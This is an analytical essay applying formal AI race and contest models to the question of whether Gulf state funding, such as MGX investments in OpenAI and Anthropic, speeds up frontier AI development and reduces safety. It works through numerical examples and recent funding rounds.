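Race models are formal models in which competitors choose how much to spend, and how much safety to give up, to be first. They usually include only competitors, but the UAE and Saudi Arabia are mostly outside funders, which finance competitors without competing themselves. Adding a funder to the models can speed up the race or leave it unchanged, depending mainly on whether the developers could have raised the money elsewhere.

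### Safety and the loser's payoff

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When µ is high, skill counts for much more than cutting corners.

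A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team succeeds, the team receives the loser's payoff of 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the others. A team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, while a team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more than letting a rival win. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster for nothing. It stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

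s × e / µ = 1 / n, so s = µ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If the loser's payoff rises from 0 to 0.4, enmity falls to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to about 17%. Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know more, which produce these risks when µ = 1:

| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.6 | Three teams, e = 1 | Three teams, e = 0.6 |
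| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 17% | 67% | 44% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 58% | 75% | 66% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 48% | 75% | 59% |

When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team lowers its safety just far enough that the runner-up has nothing to gain by competing. If its lead in capability is Δ, it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, again capped at 1, so closer races are more dangerous.

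The model does not include money, but suppose a funder could buy capability for a team. Giving every team the same amount would leave the leads, and therefore the safety levels, unchanged. Helping only the runner-up would be much worse. If e is 1 and the funder cuts the leader's lead from 0.5 to 0.2, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. Giving the same help to the leader instead would widen the lead to 0.8 and reduce the chance of disaster to 20%.

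*Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) reports a similar result about effort in an economic model of a patent race. The leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder if the follower catches up. MGX owns shares in three rivals, so its effect on safety would depend on which of them its money helped most. It has not published the amounts that would settle this.

### Spending as a contest

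Economists often use a simpler contest, in which a competitor's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. Take two rivals, a prize of 100 and a loser's payoff of L. A developer that spends x against a rival's y can expect

100 × x / (x + y) + L × y / (x + y) − x

Another unit of spending raises its chance of winning by y / (x + y)², and winning is worth 100 − L more than losing. The developer stops when that extra unit brings back exactly one unit. Since the rivals are alike, they spend the same amount, and the condition becomes

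(100 − L) / (4x) = 1, so x = (100 − L) / 4

Each spends 25 if the loser gets nothing and 15 if the loser gets 40.

How much the rivals spend depends on where the loser's 40 comes from. If the technology benefits everybody, the loser can get 40 while the winner keeps 100. If the winner has to hand over 40 of its own 100, it keeps 60, so winning is worth only 20 more than losing and each rival spends 5. This holds only if the rivals believe the winner will pay. If they thought there was an even chance of that, each would expect 20 from losing and 80 from winning, and would spend 15.

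Gulf access deals do not have this calming effect. A contract that lets the UAE use OpenAI's models makes an OpenAI win more valuable to the UAE, but it does not make losing any better for Anthropic, so the two developers have as much reason to outspend each other as before.

### When a state would race

The same kind of reasoning applies to a state that is deciding whether to make a dominance bid. An access bet is worth q × h × a × V before costs, as in the break-even formula. If p is the state's chance of winning, racing is worth q × p × V. Assume for now that a state which races loses its access. It should then race if

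q × (p − h × a) × V > the extra cost of racing

When V is very large, the cost hardly matters, and the choice depends on whether p exceeds h × a. A huge prize alone does not give a weak state a reason to race, because it raises the value of access in the same proportion.

The threshold can be low, though. With a 1% share and a 50% chance that the winner honours it, h × a is 0.5%. AI companies raised $416.6 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Dealroom figures in Ya Libnan's *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026). If that pace continued all year and a state put MGX's planned $10 billion a year into its own attempt, the state would account for about 1.2% of the spending. If every dollar counted equally, its chance of winning would also be about 1.2%, which is above the threshold, so it ought to race.

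A Gulf state's chance of winning the race is probably well below its share of spending, because it lacks the leaders' researchers and the US could refuse to sell chips to a competitor. American control of chips may therefore give the UAE a stronger reason not to race than the size or quality of its access does.

That control also supports the assumption that a state loses its access if it races. If the UAE could race, lose and still collect its share, racing would be worth p + (1 − p) × h × a for each unit of the prize, which is always more than h × a. Even a very weak state would then race if the prize were large enough. The assumption is least realistic for small efforts, since Abu Dhabi trains K2 Horizon and still buys American chips.

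So far the formula counts only what a state might gain. A state that ends up with neither the prize nor a winner that keeps its promises could also lose something it already has, such as its independence. Call that loss D, and suppose that a winner which honours the state's access also leaves it alone. The state should now race only if

p > h × (a × V + D) / (V + D)

If the loss is as large as the prize, the threshold in the example rises from 0.5% to about 25%. Fear of domination therefore makes access more attractive to a weak state, provided its rulers think the winner's chance of keeping its word is higher than their own chance of winning.

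### Smaller states in recent models

Some of the newest race models leave out smaller states. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each either race towards superintelligence or pause, and calculates how bad the outcomes must be for each choice to be in a state's own interest. The model could be extended to include a third state that neither races nor pauses but funds one of the other two, though its money would change the odds that the two main states face.

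Models that include middle powers, such as *AI Sovereignty* and Amadori and colleagues' "Vassal's Wager", have mostly looked at what these states get from their allies. But a smaller state's funding could also change the wager's odds. Suppose Gulf money raises the superpower's chance of coming first from 80% to 85%, but the faster pace lowers its chance of keeping control from 80% to 75%. If the chance of avoiding a ruinous war stays at 80%, the chance of all three, and so of the wager succeeding, falls from 51.2% to 51.0%. The funder would be very slightly worse off even before counting the money it spent.

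The risk of war is harder to model. *The Manhattan Trap* cites a war game by Gruetzemacher and colleagues in which runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict, partly because states outside the leader's alliances could see its AI as a threat to their existence. An access bet might ease that fear for the UAE but not for China, which could become more alarmed if Gulf money lengthened the American lead.

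### Two developers and an outside offer

Imagine two developers that have 15 each to spend on a prize of 100, with nothing for the loser. A funder offers each of them 10, which they must spend on the race, in return for a stake that lets the funder break even on average. The table shows what a developer can expect after costs:

| | Rival refuses | Rival accepts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer refuses | 35 | 22.5 |
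| Developer accepts | 37.5 | 25 |

If both refuse, each spends 15 for an even chance of winning 100, which leaves an expected 35. If only one accepts, it spends 25 of the total of 40 and wins 62.5% of the time. After subtracting its own 15 and a stake worth 10, it expects 37.5. Its rival wins 37.5% of the time and expects 22.5 after spending 15. If both accept, each again has an even chance and expects 50 − 15 − 10, or 25.

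Accepting the outside money is better whatever the rival does, so both accept, and both end up 10 worse off than if both had refused. Total spending rises from 30 to 50, which makes the race faster, but the odds stay even.

When both developers accept, the funder owns 20% of each and collects 20 whoever wins, which is what it paid. It could also charge more. Either developer would give up as much as 12.5 in expected value for the funder's 10, because refusing would put it at a disadvantage. The funder would then profit from a rivalry that its own offer had made more expensive.

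Anthropic's change of mind about Gulf money resembles a developer's choice in this table. Dario Amodei wrote to staff in July 2025 that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" in capital, and that without it, it was "substantially harder to stay on the frontier" (Oladimeji, 2025, *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments*). MGX was already backing OpenAI by then, so a rival developer could have good reason to take Gulf money even if it disliked doing so.

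If the loser's payoff were 40, neither developer would take the offer. Each would already be spending 15, which is as much as it wanted to spend, and if only one accepted, its expected payoff would fall from 55 to 52.5. Outside money is therefore most tempting when developers expect losing to be disastrous, which is also when a faster race is most dangerous.

The odds stay even only between the developers that get the money. If a Chinese developer also spends 15 but receives no outside funds, the two American companies' combined chance of winning rises from 67% to 77% when both accept the money. An American official might think this gain justified a faster race, even though neither company had gained on the other.

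Whether the funder makes the race safer depends on what it would have done otherwise. If it had kept its 20 out of AI, total spending would have been 30 rather than 50. If it had spent the 20 on a model of its own, the total would still have been 50, but with three competitors instead of two. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, with maximum enmity and no information, that third team raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%. Paying for access is safer than a serious bid for dominance, but probably not safer than staying out.

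### Whether Gulf money is additional

Money is additional if a developer would have spent less without it. The funding example assumes the funder's money is additional, because it gives each developer only 15. If each could have raised 25 from other investors, neither would have needed the funder's 10. A developer that accepted the 10 and spent it as well would be spending 35 against its rival's 25, and its expected payoff would fall from 25 to 23.3.

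MGX's own planned spending over half a year is at most $5 billion, or 1.2% of what AI companies raised in the first half of 2026. Its $49 billion fund equals 12% of that total, but this comparison overstates MGX's effect because it will spend the fund over several years and on more than model developers, and some of its outside investors might have bought AI shares without it.

Gulf money almost certainly added nothing to what Anthropic raised in its November 2026 listing. Investors ordered nearly seven times the shares on offer, so another buyer would have taken MGX's shares at the same price. Anthropic raised $188.5 billion that year in two private rounds and the public offering. By late 2026 it could hardly have claimed to need Gulf money to stay at the frontier, though that may well have been true in July 2025.

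OpenAI's autumn round is a better test because other investors hesitated. Stanciuc reported that in early October the company was seeking $30 billion at a fixed valuation of about $1.4 trillion, with no lead investor, and that UAE funds were discussing investing up to $10 billion. Some investors objected to the valuation. By late October, OpenAI had cut it to $1.25 trillion, and UAE investors were leading the round with the American firm Coatue (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*).

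OpenAI closed the initial part of the round, $11 billion, on 6 November. SoftBank and MGX took part, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). Other backers included the asset manager T. Rowe Price and the venture firm Sequoia. The whole round may reach only $20 billion because OpenAI scaled it back after a sell-off in AI shares, according to *OpenAI首期融资110亿美元到账 估值升至1.25万亿美元* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that cites Bloomberg.

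Capital was scarcer that month than in the spring, so OpenAI was less likely to have found the UAE's money elsewhere. But Abu Dhabi did not have to pay the price that others had rejected, which makes its purchase look more like an ordinary investment. OpenAI could also have cut the price again to attract other buyers. Raising $10 billion means selling about 0.8% of the company at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, or about 1% at $1 trillion. If that cut had brought in enough other buyers, OpenAI's owners would have given up about 0.2 percentage points more of the company to replace the UAE's money, and its research would not have slowed.

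Even if all $10 billion was additional, it would cover only about a month of OpenAI's planned spending on computing. Dina reports that OpenAI told investors in February that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a report by The Information that the company also has more than $665 billion in commitments for chips and data centres. The largest UAE contribution under discussion would cover 1.5% of that.

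Electricity may be harder to replace than cash. OpenAI was negotiating for more computing capacity from the UAE alongside the funding round, according to one person Dina cites. That capacity would speed up the race mainly if American sites are short of power rather than chips.

### Owners of several rivals

Under overlapping or common ownership, a fund owns shares in competing companies, so it does not gain when one of them merely takes business from another. In *Overlapping Ownership, R&D Spillovers, and Antitrust Policy*, López and Vives (2016) modelled firms that invest in research to reduce their costs, and found that shared owners lead each firm to take its rivals' profits into account.

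Suppose that managers in the spending contest value a dollar of the rival's profit at w dollars of their own. Losing a prize of 100 to the rival is then worth 100w to them instead of nothing, so each developer spends 25 × (1 − w). Spending falls to 15 each at w = 0.4, the same as with a loser's payoff of 40, and to zero at w = 1, where neither has a reason to race.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reaches a similar result with a hazard included. Each of N laboratories chooses how much research to do, and a laboratory that speeds up improves its odds of winning but bears only part of the danger it adds. The prize's incentive to speed up grows with (N − 1)/N, which is a half for two laboratories and two-thirds for three. If the industry instead chose one level of research to maximise everyone's total payoff, the prize would no longer reward going faster, because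 some laboratory would win it at any speed. The joint gain from having the technology earlier would still be a reason to go faster.

A common owner would need control to bring that about. MGX has perhaps 1% of the general vote at Anthropic, which gives managers there very little reason to care about its shares in OpenAI. Even if they set w at 0.01, each developer in the contest would spend 24.75 instead of 25. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and as suppliers they have more influence over both companies than MGX does. They also sell the computing that developers use, or the chips for it, so a slower race could reduce their revenue.

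López and Vives found that common ownership reduces research when little knowledge leaks between firms and increases it when a lot does. If a discovery mainly takes customers from a rival, a common owner loses on one holding what it gains on the other. If the rival can copy the discovery, the owner gains on both, so the research is worth more to the owner than to either firm alone. Frontier developers keep their best methods secret, but ideas spread when people change jobs, so it isn't clear which case applies. The model also describes firms that gradually cut costs and share a market, not firms competing for a decisive prize.

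Shared owners may also reduce the number of competitors. Vives and Vravosinos (2024), in *Free entry*, found that when existing firms have more overlapping ownership, fewer of them usually enter a product market, which tends to harm welfare. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, fewer teams usually means less danger. Overlapping ownership that an antitrust authority would want to break up could therefore make a race safer, if the shared owners had enough power to reduce the number of teams.

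### Licensing by the winner

When the winner of a race licenses its technology, the loser benefits too, which should reduce the incentive to race. Katz and Shapiro (1987), in *R&D Rivalry with Licensing or Imitation*, studied two firms trying to develop an innovation that might spread afterwards. They found that the usual conclusions about research races need not hold if the loser can benefit from the discovery. They also found that industry leaders tend to develop minor innovations, but develop major ones only when imitation is difficult.

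Winners are least willing to license the most important discoveries. *On the Licensing of Innovations* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) models two competing producers and finds that equally efficient firms tend to license minor innovations to each other but not major ones. A firm can gain more by keeping a major innovation and driving its rival out than the rival could pay for a licence. A decisive prize would be an extreme case of a major innovation, so the prospect of a licence should do little to calm a race for one.

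A Gulf state is more likely than a rival developer to get a licence from the winner. The UAE buys AI services and sells few that compete with OpenAI's, so a winner could serve it without creating a serious competitor. But such a licence would again improve the payoff of a party that was not racing. OpenAI and Anthropic would slow down only if they expected licences from each other.

### Conditions on safety

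A fund with equal stakes in every team should care about safety more than the teams do. It gains the same whichever team wins, so its enmity is effectively zero, but it loses everything in a disaster. In the two-team case with e = 1 and no information, a fund that owned 1% of each team could expect 0.5% of the prize at the safety level the teams choose. If it could persuade both teams to choose total safety, it could expect 1%.

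A funder would have to persuade both teams to accept total safety at once. If only one accepted and the other kept its safety level at 0.5, the safer team's chance of winning would fall from 50% to 12.5%, so it would refuse any money with that condition attached. Only an investor in both teams could offer each the same terms. MGX could offer them to three developers but not to Google DeepMind, and those three could probably raise the money elsewhere.

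A developer might accept funding terms that reveal its progress more readily than terms that limit its speed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that would both prefer a slower, safer pace but can cheat in secret. Both firms racing is always an equilibrium, however quickly each can detect the other's actions. Whether they can sustain a slower pace depends on the level of risk and on how long cheating stays hidden. If the agreed pace is half of full speed, a firm that secretly works at full speed for six months gains a lasting lead equal to three months of full-speed work. The paper suggests that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, perhaps through an embedded evaluator such as METR.

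This differs from the table of risks, where teams that know more take more risks, because Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose its level of safety only once. Knowing that a rival is close then only gives a team a reason to take more risks. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* lets firms respond to each other over time, so a firm that expects to be caught has less to gain by cheating. Frontier developers release models every few months and can change their plans, so the repeated model is probably closer to their situation, at least until one of them gets far enough ahead to ignore how the others respond.

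No Gulf fund has publicly attached a safety condition to an investment in a frontier developer. Anthropic intended its Gulf deals to be narrow and purely financial so that investors would gain no leverage over its technology, according to *Anthropic to Seek Gulf State Investments Despite Ethical Concerns*, a summary of reports on Amodei's message by the aggregator Particle.news. That would block demands for more caution as well as harmful ones. Biddle reported that Amodei conceded such investors would acquire "some soft power". An investor could use this to ask for outside evaluations, though there is no sign that MGX has.

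The conditions that have become public do not include guardrails on AI. Humain wants the start-ups it backs to run their computing or hire staff in Saudi Arabia, and Washington's terms for G42 are meant to keep chips and computing away from China. The UAE's AI minister has called at the United Nations for guardrails on AI, but Abu Dhabi's funds do not appear to have written any into their contracts. Shareholder agreements at private companies are usually confidential, so OpenAI or xAI could have agreed to such a clause without outsiders knowing.

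Gulf money may have made OpenAI a little more cautious. Stanciuc reports that the company postponed its stock-market listing to 2027 at the earliest, citing its focus on AI safety, and then presented the funding round led by UAE investors as a bridge to that listing. A company that can raise money privately has less need to impress public shareholders every quarter. But OpenAI can also spend the money on computing, and nothing publicly known about the round requires it to slow down.
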